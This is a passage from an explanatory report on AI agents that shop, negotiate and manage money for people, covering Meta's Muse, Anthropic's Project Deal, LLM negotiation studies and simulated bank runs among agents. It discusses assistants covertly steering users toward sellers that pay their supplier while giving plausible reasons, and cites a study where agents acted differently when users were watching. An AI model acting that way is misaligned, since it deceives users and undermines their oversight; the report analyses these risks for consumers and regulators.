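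None of this is evidence of disloyalty. Skechers may have seemed a safe match for a small budget. The test was also too small to detect a bias toward sellers who pay, and it did not compare them with sellers who don't. It does show how much an assistant can narrow a choice before its user sees it. A reporter who knew the price of trainers noticed the missing brands, but a grandparent might not have.

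Paid placement could affect Muse's results even if Meta never sold any. Since 24 November, Muse has passed shopping lists to Walmart, whose system then finds the products, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). Walmart also sells sponsored positions to brands, and Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* raises the question of what will happen to them once an agent does the browsing. If Walmart mixed paid results in with the rest, Muse could pass on a slanted list without detecting the slant. A shopper on a web page can at least look for the word "sponsored", but, as Mills points out, a conversational answer may not show which sellers were left out.

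Defaults can steer people even when no one has paid to promote a particular product. Muse connects directly to its partners' systems but has to use a browser at many other shops, so buying from a partner will often be easier. Approval settings matter too. Walmart lets customers approve every purchase themselves or let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, without asking each time. Setting a limit is more convenient, but the customer loses a chance to notice a poor choice before the agent buys.

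Personal data could make all of this more effective. Mills warns that AI could work out which prompts, wording or obstacles sway each individual and adjust them during the conversation. An assistant with access to someone's email and calendar might learn that she accepts the first offer when she is travelling. Meta's promise about its advertising systems would not rule this out, because the assistant could use the information in its own recommendations. Meta plans to release a version of Muse later in 2026 that encrypts a user's data with a key only the user holds. That would stop Meta from reading the data, but the company could still write the agent's instructions.

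Meta has been less restrained with an older product, its Meta AI chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that conversations with the chatbot would start to influence the ads people saw, with no way to opt out except to stop using it. In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also tailor the chatbot's answers using information from other businesses, such as purchases on their websites. It removed a control that had let people disconnect that information from their accounts, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses*. These changes show that Meta can alter how it uses data people have already handed over, which is a reason to want its promises about Muse to be binding. Muse has different rules, though, and Meta's handling of the chatbot does not establish that it will break those promises.

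Emotional reliance is the hardest of these influences to measure. Users can give their Muse a name, an avatar and a manner of speaking, and it contacts them unprompted with suggestions. People may come to treat such an assistant as a friend and be less likely to ask whether someone paid for its recommendations. Attachment could also lead them to share more information. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Fortune that the obvious next concern was whether chatbots would nudge people into disclosing information that makes them easier to target. These concerns apply to companion-like software in general, and nobody has shown that Meta uses attachment to sell things.

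### How far people already rely on AI with money

The best evidence on consumer trust comes from a Mills-commissioned survey of 5,026 British adults. About 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already use AI for financial services, 57% agreed. The survey cannot show whether good experiences built that trust or whether people who already trusted AI were more likely to try it.

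The survey also asked people which kinds of financial AI they would definitely or probably use. Some 36% chose an AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% one that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% one that acts on its own towards goals they have set. Most respondents had never tried such products, so actual use could be higher or lower. In the United States, only 8% of shoppers use agents to make purchases, according to a Salesforce report that Reuters cites.

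People seem willing to use AI without especially trusting it. Among AI users in the British survey, 71% trusted it to give useful guidance, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information and 21% to handle personal information responsibly. That scepticism is healthy, but it may not protect people from an accurate recommendation that leaves out a better offer. Mills also identifies a group, 7% of adults, who have little confidence in their ability to use AI but are relatively trusting of what it tells them.

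Misplaced trust in AI could do the most damage in debt advice. Only about 100 respondents, or 2% of the sample, had looked for debt advice in the previous year, but 45% of them had used AI to help. Debt advisers told the review that they had to guide clients back to a safer course after general-purpose AI gave those clients wrong answers. Only 40% of all respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if such a tool gave them bad financial advice.

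### Why a more able assistant makes this harder

A user who suspects her assistant of bias can repeat its search. This is easy if the assistant compared three kettles and much harder if it compared 300 insurance policies on price, exclusions and the insurer's record of paying claims. With so many considerations, several policies will be defensible, and a capable assistant can give a good reason for choosing one whose insurer pays the assistant's supplier. A less capable assistant would be more likely to reveal its bias through a poor explanation.

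Good results can also hide an assistant's bias toward the company that supplies it. Suppose an assistant saves a household $300 a year on its bills but could have saved $400 by ignoring that company's deals. The household can see the $300 by comparing its bills with last year's, but the bills don't show the other $100. As assistants improve, the visible savings may grow and leave more room for a loss that nobody notices.

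Mills observes that AI systems store what they learn about their users, which improves the service but also makes it harder to switch. A woman who has used an assistant for three years would have to teach a new one her preferences, reconnect her accounts and set every permission again. If she values that effort at $150 and the assistant's bias costs her $40 a year, switching to an unbiased one would take nearly four years to pay off. She might sensibly stay even if she knew about the bias, and a supplier that understood this could take a moderate amount from her every year without losing her. Mills adds that people who hand over their decisions may become less able to question recommendations or to manage when the service fails.

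More capable AI could also help the user. A good rival assistant might rebuild most of her setup from old emails and receipts in an afternoon, and she could ask it to check a large purchase before she approved it. The rival would need access to her records for both tasks, and its check would be of little use if the same sellers paid both assistants' suppliers.

### Duties, audits and the freedom to leave

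The most direct remedy is a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit, which human agents owe their principals. Riedl and Desai propose training AI agents to be loyal to their users except where that would break the law. They hope companies will adopt this as good practice before governments impose rigid rules, and suggest that doing so could reduce the companies' exposure to lawsuits. A legally enforceable duty would have to bind the company rather than the software.

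The main objection is that a strict duty could prohibit the fees that keep an assistant free for users. If suppliers had to rely on subscriptions, many people would not have an assistant, because only 11% of the AI users in Mills's survey pay for AI for personal use or study. A milder duty could allow fees as long as the agent told the user about them and ignored them when ranking products. This seems better, but disclosure alone would not be enough, since people would soon skip a notice that appeared with every suggestion.

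British law already gives users of AI agents some protection. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, says that suppliers of agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and must not mislead them or leave out key information (CMA (2026)). Its policy paper on AI agents lists hidden incentives among the risks of a shopping and finance agent, according to the law firm Ashurst. Before Muse launched in Britain, the regulator persuaded Meta to make its terms fairer. The terms now commit Meta to "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), which cites WIRED. Care is a lower standard than loyalty, because an agent could search the market carefully and still choose the seller that pays the agent's provider.

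Enforcing any of these rules would require audits. An auditor could offer an agent two identical products from different sellers, vary which seller pays a fee, and repeat the request 1,000 times. An agent that ignored fees would choose the paying seller about half the time, so a result of 60% would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A single household could not detect this bias from its own shopping, because even an unbiased agent would have more than a one-in-three chance of picking the paying seller at least six times in ten such purchases. The log of actions that Muse gives its users may not help either, since it may not list the offers the agent passed over.

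Audits are difficult because the product keeps changing. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an update which adds a data source or reduces human oversight can alter the legal assessment, and a supplier can rewrite a system prompt more easily than it can release an update. An auditor's test accounts also lack the years of personal history that might shape the advice a real customer gets. Regular unannounced tests would address some of these problems, but they need either the supplier's cooperation or a legal power to require them. According to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, Meta has agreed to report voluntarily to Britain's data protection regulator. But it turned down the Financial Conduct Authority's suggestion of a joint test before launch, according to Media Drum World. Meta said it had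 "engaged constructively" with regulators.

Portability would make it easier to leave an assistant by letting users take their history, preferences and permissions to another one. The possibility of leaving would also discipline suppliers even if their customers stayed. But the most useful part of the history may be the hardest to move. A list of past orders is easy to export, but another system might not be able to use much of what the old one had inferred from them. A complete export would also put details of a household's finances, health and habits in one file that a thief could steal, and it would include information about other people, such as the friends whose diets Muse stores. It would be safer to start with orders, payees and spending limits than with the whole memory.

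Users could instead choose an agent from a company with no stake in what they buy. Mills thinks this could be the most consumer-led arrangement, because such an agent could compare the whole market and filter out manipulative prompts from sellers. The investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let American customers connect their own agents to trade for them. But a company offering an independent agent also needs income, and if users will not pay, sellers' fees are the obvious substitute. The agent also needs permission from shops and banks to use their services. Amazon still keeps Muse out even though it has more than 10 million users, so even fewer retailers might accept a small newcomer, despite its better claim to loyalty.

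## Project Deal: when a weaker agent loses money unnoticed

An entirely loyal agent can still lose money for its principal if the other side's agent bargains better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Employees represented by a weaker model got worse prices than those represented by a stronger one, but rated their deals just as fair.

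### How the market worked

Each employee first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for that person's agent. One participant asked their agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it haggled in character. Everyone had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned, minus what they had spent.

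The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. A program picked agents at random, one at a time, and let each list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary English with no set procedure. They could not consult their principals while trading, and no human approved the deals. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents like this in the real world.

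Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model. The same people offered the same goods with the same instructions in every copy, so any consistent difference between Opus and Haiku users probably came from the model.

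Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, and they learned which one only after answering a survey about all four. So nobody lost money to a stronger agent. The measured losses all come from the two mixed markets, where agents bargained over real belongings but nobody carried out the deals.

### What the stronger model was worth

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The average participant took part in 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales.

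In the mixed markets, people completed an average of 2.07 more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Opus also got better prices. Anthropic estimated this price advantage by comparing prices for the same item across the four markets, accounting for which model represented the buyer and which the seller. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller would have, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The table shows these amounts as shares of the median price ($12) and the mean price ($20.05).

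| Role of the stronger agent | Advantage | Share of median price | Share of mean price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | $2.68 more | 22% | 13% |
| Buyer | $2.45 less | 20% | 12% |

The percentages based on the mean price are safer to use because the dollar figures are averages over all items, including expensive ones where a model could gain or lose more. Dividing those figures by the price of a typical cheap item exaggerates the effect, though even a 12% loss on every purchase is large.

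Someone who bought and sold as much as the average person in the real market would have lost only about $14 over the week by having Haiku instead of Opus. The gap on a single item could be larger. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

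The study's average prices probably overstate how much buyers lost by having a weaker agent. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of 30%, but these averages cover different items. With the item held constant, having a weaker agent cost the buyer less than half of that difference.

### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants rated their satisfaction with Opus deals about a fifth of a point higher on another seven-point scale, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

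The survey also asked people to rank their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. The draw had assigned 28 participants Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle.

That looks like a modest preference for Opus, and a sign test shows how little it proves. Suppose that none of the 28 could tell the difference and each chose by tossing a coin. If X is the number who end up choosing Opus, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11, in either direction, is

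2 × P(X ≥ 17) = 2 × 0.172 = 0.345

So coin tosses would produce a result like this about a third of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, which would have taken a split of 20 to 8.

The test does not prove that people failed to notice, either. Of the 28 people surveyed, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus results. If the same share of all users did, a survey of 28 people would detect the preference only about one time in six. People were also ranking whole bundles, and someone might reasonably prefer one with worse prices because it included a bike they wanted.

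The better reason to think that such losses go unnoticed is that these participants showed no clear preference even though they could compare what four sets of agents had achieved with the same goods. A real customer sees only one result. She can spot a strange purchase, such as the snowboard that one agent bought for an employee who already owned the same model, but she cannot tell from a $38 sale that another agent would have got $65.

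### How far the result can be trusted

The participants were volunteers at an AI company, trading with colleagues for small sums. One asked his agent to be nice and not haggle because he would be dealing with coworkers. A car dealer's agent would have no such instruction. People might also have checked more carefully if they had stood to lose $1,000.

Anthropic also ran the study itself, and it sells both models. It has a commercial interest in finding that the more expensive model gets better deals, though the finding that customers could not tell the difference is less helpful to it.

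An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but that effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The price estimates are significant, but they cover only completed deals, which were not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its price advantage came from that rather than from haggling, though the seller would benefit either way.

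Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices, the effect was no longer significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which instructions mattered more. Entrants wrote and refined prompts for agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better than cold ones, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). One designer told an agent to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. Before making an offer, the overall winner worked out its aims and the point at which it would walk away.

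The two findings are compatible, because a prompt someone has worked on for a competition is very different from a remark in a ten-minute interview. But if carefully written instructions can make up for a weaker model, the benefit will go mostly to people who know how to write them.

### Other experiments with unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over more expensive goods (electronics, vehicles and property) in simulations, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. They compared deals between two equally strong agents with deals in which one side had a weaker model.

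Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than strong ones, while weak sellers took in 7% to 14% less. The buyers' percentage loss was much smaller than the 12% in Project Deal, but the average payment was about $1.4 million, so 2% came to nearly $30,000. A listed retail price may have limited how much weak buyers overpaid, whereas an item like a broken folding bike has no listed price.

Weaker models also made mistakes that a user would notice. GPT-3.5 went over the buyer's budget in 6% of cases, and a small Qwen model did so in 12%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent that was supposed to spend $500 on an iPhone but agreed to pay $900.

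A generous budget caused a less noticeable loss. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and the seller then set its price to match, occasionally above the retail price. Others accepted the first offer within the budget. Average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points larger at the lowest budget than at the highest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer who cannot afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, the gap suggests that people should be wary of giving an agent a high spending limit just to be safe.

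These were simulations with models that are now old, and another model estimated the wholesale costs. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used newer models. In its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The main question was how they divided the surplus, the combined profit from the deal.

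When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept 65% of the surplus and made an average profit of $931. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept 48% and made $680. As in Project Deal, the stronger model did better whether it was buying or selling.

The paper's statement that capability "promotes balanced outcomes" seems to suggest the opposite. It refers to a side test in which OpenAI models bargained against copies of themselves over a product with a higher retail price. GPT-5.2 buyers took 41% of the surplus, while buyers using the much weaker GPT-4o-mini took 67%. At the original price, though, the weaker model's split was slightly closer to even. Because both sides used the same model, the test also cannot show what happens when a weak agent bargains with a strong one.

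Capability did not always decide the outcome between models from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to flagships from OpenAI and Google. The agents' instructions mattered even more than the model. Liang and Xu told each agent how much a delay would reduce its payoff, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the agents split the surplus. A household would probably not know such a setting existed, while a company could tune it by trial and error.

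*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that better models do not negotiate better. The study tested four small OpenAI models on the sale of a house, again with each model bargaining against itself, so the result is weak evidence about negotiations between unequal agents. It does illustrate how a loss can go unnoticed. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human negotiators typically settled at $230,000, but two of the models typically settled at $225,000. A homeowner with such an agent would have received her minimum price and never learned that the buyer would have paid up to $10,000 more.

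Most of this evidence suggests that a stronger agent usually beats a weaker one from the same company. How much it gains is much less certain and seems to depend on the goods, the role and the opponent.

### Why an unnoticed loss goes uncorrected

Customers normally complain about a bad product, and regulators watch complaints for signs of trouble. A customer whose agent sold her bike for $38 has nothing to complain about, because the agent followed her instructions, the buyer paid and the price was above her minimum. A regulator that relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded from Project Deal that Haiku served people about as well as Opus.

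Her own records would be as little help here as in detecting a biased assistant. Anthropic measured the price gap using 782 completed transactions, many of them repeat sales of the same item. People can also lose money this way without bargaining. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes tests in which the flights one model recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users.

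People who cannot see that their agent bargains badly also have no reason to switch to a better one, so competition does less to improve these agents. The agent's supplier gains little from spending more on a better model, and a rival with a better model struggles to justify a higher price. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service of this kind, but they might have chosen one by its price or manner because they could not judge how well it bargained.

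Informed consent is the hardest of the three. People can reasonably choose a cheap agent and accept somewhat worse deals, just as they choose cheap insurance with a higher excess. But insurance customers can read the excess in the policy, while a user can't know what a weak agent will cost her when she signs up, because that depends on which agents it will face. If a shop switched to a stronger agent the following month, her deals would get worse even though her own agent hadn't changed.

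### Who would have the better agent

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. All three could affect bargaining. The best models already negotiate at the level of business-school students, according to *PieArena* (2026), so people without an agent might do worst. A person with many agents could have them approach 50 sellers at once and take the best offer.

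Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have access to basic agents and companies to charge more for better planning, reliability and tools. A flat subscription would favour people who spend more. Suppose a better bargaining agent costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. If it saves 12% on negotiated purchases, as in Project Deal, it pays for itself once a household negotiates $2,000 of purchases a year. If it saves 2%, as in the simulated consumer market, the threshold is $12,000. A household below the threshold would save money overall by keeping the basic agent, but would pay slightly more for each negotiated purchase.

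AI agents could also narrow existing gaps. Many people hate haggling or are bad at it, and even a mediocre agent might get them a better deal than they would alone. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing kinds of inequality. It also argues that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users.

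How much this matters depends on how common haggling becomes. Most shops in rich countries charge everyone the listed price, so an agent's bargaining skill makes no difference there. But Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to GlobeNewswire. If shops began to negotiate with each customer's agent, losses that now affect used car and house sales could spread to groceries.

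### Telling people how good their agent is

Suppliers could be required to disclose how well their agents bargain. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) shows what a test might look like. It tests 13 models against a simulated counterpart that behaves in much the same way towards all of them, so differences in the results come from the models. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 performed differently as a seller than as a buyer, so a single score would not be enough.

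Testing every agent against the same opponent is fair but less realistic. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 54% of the surplus as a buyer against a copy of itself and 67% against other companies' flagship models. A useful label would therefore need to report results against several opponents, preferably in money. Most people would learn more from "Buyers using this agent paid 3% more for a used car than buyers using the best one" than from a score out of 100.

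Watching an agent at work could not replace such tests. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents made 5.0 offers on average when the user took part in the conversation and 2.9 when the user was absent. An agent that keeps negotiating during a trial may settle sooner once its owner stops paying attention.

Disclosure could also backfire if it showed a seller's agent that the buyer's agent was weak, because the seller's agent could then wait for a better offer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another proposal with the same problem, which is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Someone would have to check those credentials, and a shop with a strong agent would have little reason to use a weaker one for some of its customers. People with weak agents might find that few sellers would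 deal with them. The paper does not suggest that a solution will be easy.

### Benchmark prices

A benchmark price would let the customer compare her agent's price with what other people had recently paid for the same thing, either before she approved the purchase or soon afterwards. This should work well for phones, flights and new cars. It would catch any agent that paid more than the retail price, without anyone having to understand how the agent bargained.

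A price benchmark would work badly for unusual goods. Anthropic could compare prices for a used bike only because it had sold the same bike several times in parallel markets. Losses that most buyers share also don't show up in an average. If nine buyers in ten have weak agents and overpay by 10%, the benchmark is 9% too high, and a customer who pays the usual price will think she has done well. A regulator or consumer group could avoid this by sending test agents of different quality to the same seller and publishing the difference in the prices they get.

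Simple limits can stop the worst deals. In the supply-chain experiments, the weakest group of models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, despite instructions not to. Liang and Xu recommend having separate software check the profit before such a model signs anything. A household could similarly set a spending cap that the agent cannot override, which would have blocked the $900 iPhone. The agent could still accept a poor price within the cap.

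### A public agent, or restraint on strong ones

A government could provide everyone with an agent, or pay for one. Sharp and colleagues suggest that public-good agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits people are entitled to, and that widely available consumer agents could compare prices and negotiate. A government-funded agent would not need fees from sellers, so it would avoid the conflict of interest that a free commercial assistant may have.

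The supply-chain results suggest that the public agent could prevent most of the serious mistakes by raising everyone to the level of mid-range models. Those models signed loss-making contracts at a rate of 0.6%, against 19.2% for the weakest group. Providing the agent should also get cheaper as the cost of running models falls. But it would not make bargaining equal. GPT-5-mini, a mid-range model, still gave up a larger share of the surplus to GPT-5.2 than to a copy of itself. Companies could always buy something better than the public agent, and a government that tried to keep up would have to keep spending heavily.

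Developers could instead restrain their strongest agents. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Such restraint conflicts with loyalty, because a principal who pays for a good negotiator wants it to use its advantage. A ban on lying, or on exploiting an obvious miscalculation by the other agent, would be easier to defend than a ban on bargaining well. But it would not prevent most of the losses in Project Deal, since nothing in the study suggests that Opus had to cheat to get $65 for the bike.

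For necessities such as food, energy and basic insurance, it may be simpler to prevent haggling by requiring sellers to charge every customer the posted price. People with excellent agents would lose the discounts they could have negotiated. But nobody would pay more for electricity because of a weak agent, and customers could check their bills against the posted price without knowing anything about AI.

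## Simulated bank runs among AI agents

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw at once because each expects the others to withdraw first. It can leave nearly everyone worse off, even when every agent does what its own principal would want. In Project Deal, by contrast, one side's loss was the other side's gain. In one set of simulations from 2026, banks whose depositors were AI agents failed about three-quarters of the time, although the banks could have paid everyone in full if the agents had waited.

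### How a sound bank can fail

A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time but lends most of the money out for months or years, so it cannot pay everyone at once. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that expectations of either survival or a run can therefore be self-fulfilling. Depositors do best to leave their money in if they expect others to do the same, and the bank survives, but if they expect a run, they do best to join it, and the bank fails.

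Suppose 100 depositors have each put 1 into a bank that holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans. The loans will repay 88 next year, but a buyer would pay only 48 for them today. The bank can therefore pay out at most 68 now. Anyone who withdraws now gets 1 until the money runs out, and those who wait share whatever the bank has next year.

The first 20 withdrawals come out of the bank's cash and do no harm. After that, the bank must sell about 1.67 of loans to raise each 1 that it pays out. If k people withdraw, with k between 20 and 68, each person who waits gets

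1.1 × (80 − (k − 20) / 0.6) / (100 − k)

| People who withdraw today | What each person who waits gets next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 1.10 |
| 29 | 1.01 |
| 30 | just under 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.66 |
| 68 | 0 |

A depositor does better by waiting if she expects at most 29 others to withdraw, and by withdrawing if she expects 30 or more. In the second case, an agent that rushes to withdraw her money serves her well. But if all 100 agents do this, the depositors get a total of 68 instead of 108, and 32 of them get nothing.

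The theory does not specify what moves depositors from one outcome to the other. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) explains that in the basic model it could be any event that everyone sees and expects to matter to the others. Later models let researchers calculate how likely a run is by giving each depositor slightly different information, but the answer depends on assumptions about who knows what.

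### The FRAIL experiments

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes a simulation called FRAIL, built to test which outcome AI agents would reach. Fifteen agents held 15 units of deposits in one bank for up to twelve rounds. In each round, every agent saw the previous round's figures for the bank's cash, long-term assets and withdrawals. It then stated how likely it was to withdraw, and a program randomly drew its choice using that probability. Withdrawing paid 1 per unit, while staying to the end paid 1.114 if the bank survived. The agents could not communicate.

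This bank was sturdier than the one in the example. It could sell its assets early for 85% of face value, and it became insolvent only after withdrawals passed 8.48 units, more than half of all deposits. It still failed in 77% of the 35 baseline episodes (five for each of seven models). It failed in all five episodes with each of the two GPT models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM as depositors, and in none of the five with DeepSeek.

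The agents had some reason to worry, because those who stayed would recover about 84% of their deposits if the bank failed just after crossing the threshold. On those figures, a depositor who could choose only once should withdraw if she thought the bank's chance of surviving was below about 59%.

Fu and colleagues also simulated debt rollover, in which a borrower depends on its lenders to renew their loans as they fall due. Eight lenders took turns deciding whether to renew or demand repayment. The borrower defaulted in 83% of episodes, and 26 of the 29 defaults came before its first assets had matured. DeepSeek's agents bankrupted the borrower in every episode, although they had never caused the bank to fail in the earlier simulation. Testing a model in one financial setting may therefore give little indication of how it will behave in another.

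A third simulation, of crowdfunding, went better. Only 23% of projects failed to launch, partly because a backer who hesitated did not destroy what others had already contributed.

### Commitments that kept money in place

Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for agents to commit to staying. In the first, the bank offered depositors a bonus if it survived, in return for a promise to stay that they could not take back. In the second, the bank asked for a promise to stay without paying for it, and depositors could leave after giving one round's notice. In the third, depositors could form their own coalition, whose members could see how much the group had committed and needed three rounds to leave. The simulation enforced all the promises. The debt experiment had equivalent arrangements for lenders.

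| Arrangement | Bank runs that ended in failure | Debt rollovers that ended in default |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 77% | 83% |
| Paid promises | 46% | 49% |
| Unpaid promises | 29% | 37% |
| Coalition | 26% | 43% |

In the bank runs, the coalition led unpaid promises by only one episode out of 35. The coalition also did little for the two GPT models, whose banks survived only one of ten attempts with it, but Sonnet's bank went from failing every time to surviving every time.

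Commitments worked best when agents made them early. Across the bank and debt experiments, 82% of episodes succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less.

Part of the reason is that the bank could lose 8.48 of its 15 units and survive, so once coalition members had locked up the other 6.52, it was safe whatever everyone else did. Coalitions locked up 6.35 units on average in the first round alone. Confidence seems to have helped too. With coalitions available, agents that had made no promise put their chance of withdrawing at around 20%, while in the baseline that estimate rose towards 53%. In an episode with unpaid promises, one uncommitted Sonnet agent put its chance at 5%, citing the amount others had committed as a reason.

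Paying for promises was less effective because each bonus added to what the bank owed. Banks made few such offers, and agents committed 8.9 units on average, compared with 11.9 in the coalitions.

The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the promises from the effect of better information. Agents in the baseline saw only figures from the previous round, whereas agents in the commitment condition could learn about commitments before they decided. Telling depositors sooner that most others were staying might alone have prevented some of the runs.

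### What the simulation leaves out

Fu and colleagues chose a bank that could either survive or fail, so the 77% failure rate is not an estimate of how often real banks would collapse. But the result does not depend entirely on that choice, because the bank still failed in 17 of 20 episodes when they gave it more cash and better returns. The results for individual models are less certain because each had only five episodes. A model whose bank failed every time could have a true failure rate as low as 57%.

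The wording of the instructions may matter more. Each model was instructed to simulate a depositor, not to look after a customer's money, and the instructions included a reminder that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of danger. The models could have been reproducing bank panics described in their training data. Every depositor in an episode also used the same model, so the study cannot show how a group of different models would behave.

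FRAIL's most important omission is deposit insurance, which was in neither its rules nor its instructions. The US government insures each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank. In the example above, insurance would guarantee 1 to everyone who waited, so an insured depositor would gain nothing by running. Most households could safely leave their money where it was if their agents took the insurance into account.

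The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the limits of deposit insurance. Customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve (2023) pointed to the bank's heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. It also blamed the bank's managers for failing to handle basic interest rate and liquidity risks, the board for not holding them to account, and its own supervisors for not being forceful enough.

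Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing that 22 banks suffered something like a run in the month of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, mostly because of a small number of large depositors. They also cite evidence that posts on Twitter fuelled the run on Silicon Valley Bank. When they simulated the episode with a language model playing the depositors, uninsured customers were much more likely to withdraw than insured ones. An agent that manages a company's payroll account is therefore a more likely source of a run than one that manages a family's savings.

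### How much money agents could move

A slower drain on deposits could begin without any panic. In September 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, asked in a note whether an "agentic bank run" was coming. According to BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*, Slok meant agents that move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest and bring it back in time for the bills. A household with $10,000 in an average US checking account earns about $10 a year but could earn $300 to $500 elsewhere.

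JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits*. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profits, iProUP's *La IA podría generar pérdidas de u$s47.000 millones al año* reports. Reuters analyzed more than 500 US banks under a scenario in which $3.8 trillion in savings moved into accounts paying 4%. The banks would pay an extra $79 billion a year in interest, enough to wipe out the profits of 32 banks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money*. It also cites a Financial Times estimate that up to $500 billion could be at risk across the US banking system. The $500 billion is probably the value of cheap deposits to the banks, not the amount of money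 that would move, since iProUP describes a method that puts this value at 2% to 3% of the $20 trillion in US bank deposits.

These figures show what would happen if the money moved, but they are little help in predicting whether it will. Slok also assumes in his warning that every household uses an agent in this way. Citi's analysts expect a gradual shift, because people will be slow to trust agents with their savings. But savers have moved large sums before when it was easy. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* gives the example of Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that had drawn in $268 billion of idle cash by 2017 without agents.

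Moving money to another bank for higher interest differs from a bank run because the money stays in the banking system, and a bank can usually keep its deposits by paying more for them. Gulf News' *Could AI help customers earn more from their bank cash?* argues that this higher cost is a more immediate threat than a run.

Agents' search for higher interest could still make a later run more likely. Customers who never compare interest rates are probably also slow to react to rumours, which helps protect a bank in trouble. An agent that checks rates every hour would remove that protection. Fintech Takes contrasts a precise instruction, such as moving $500 whenever a balance falls below $100, with "maximize my bank account's interest income". An agent with the vaguer instruction and a live news feed might withdraw everything in response to a rumour.

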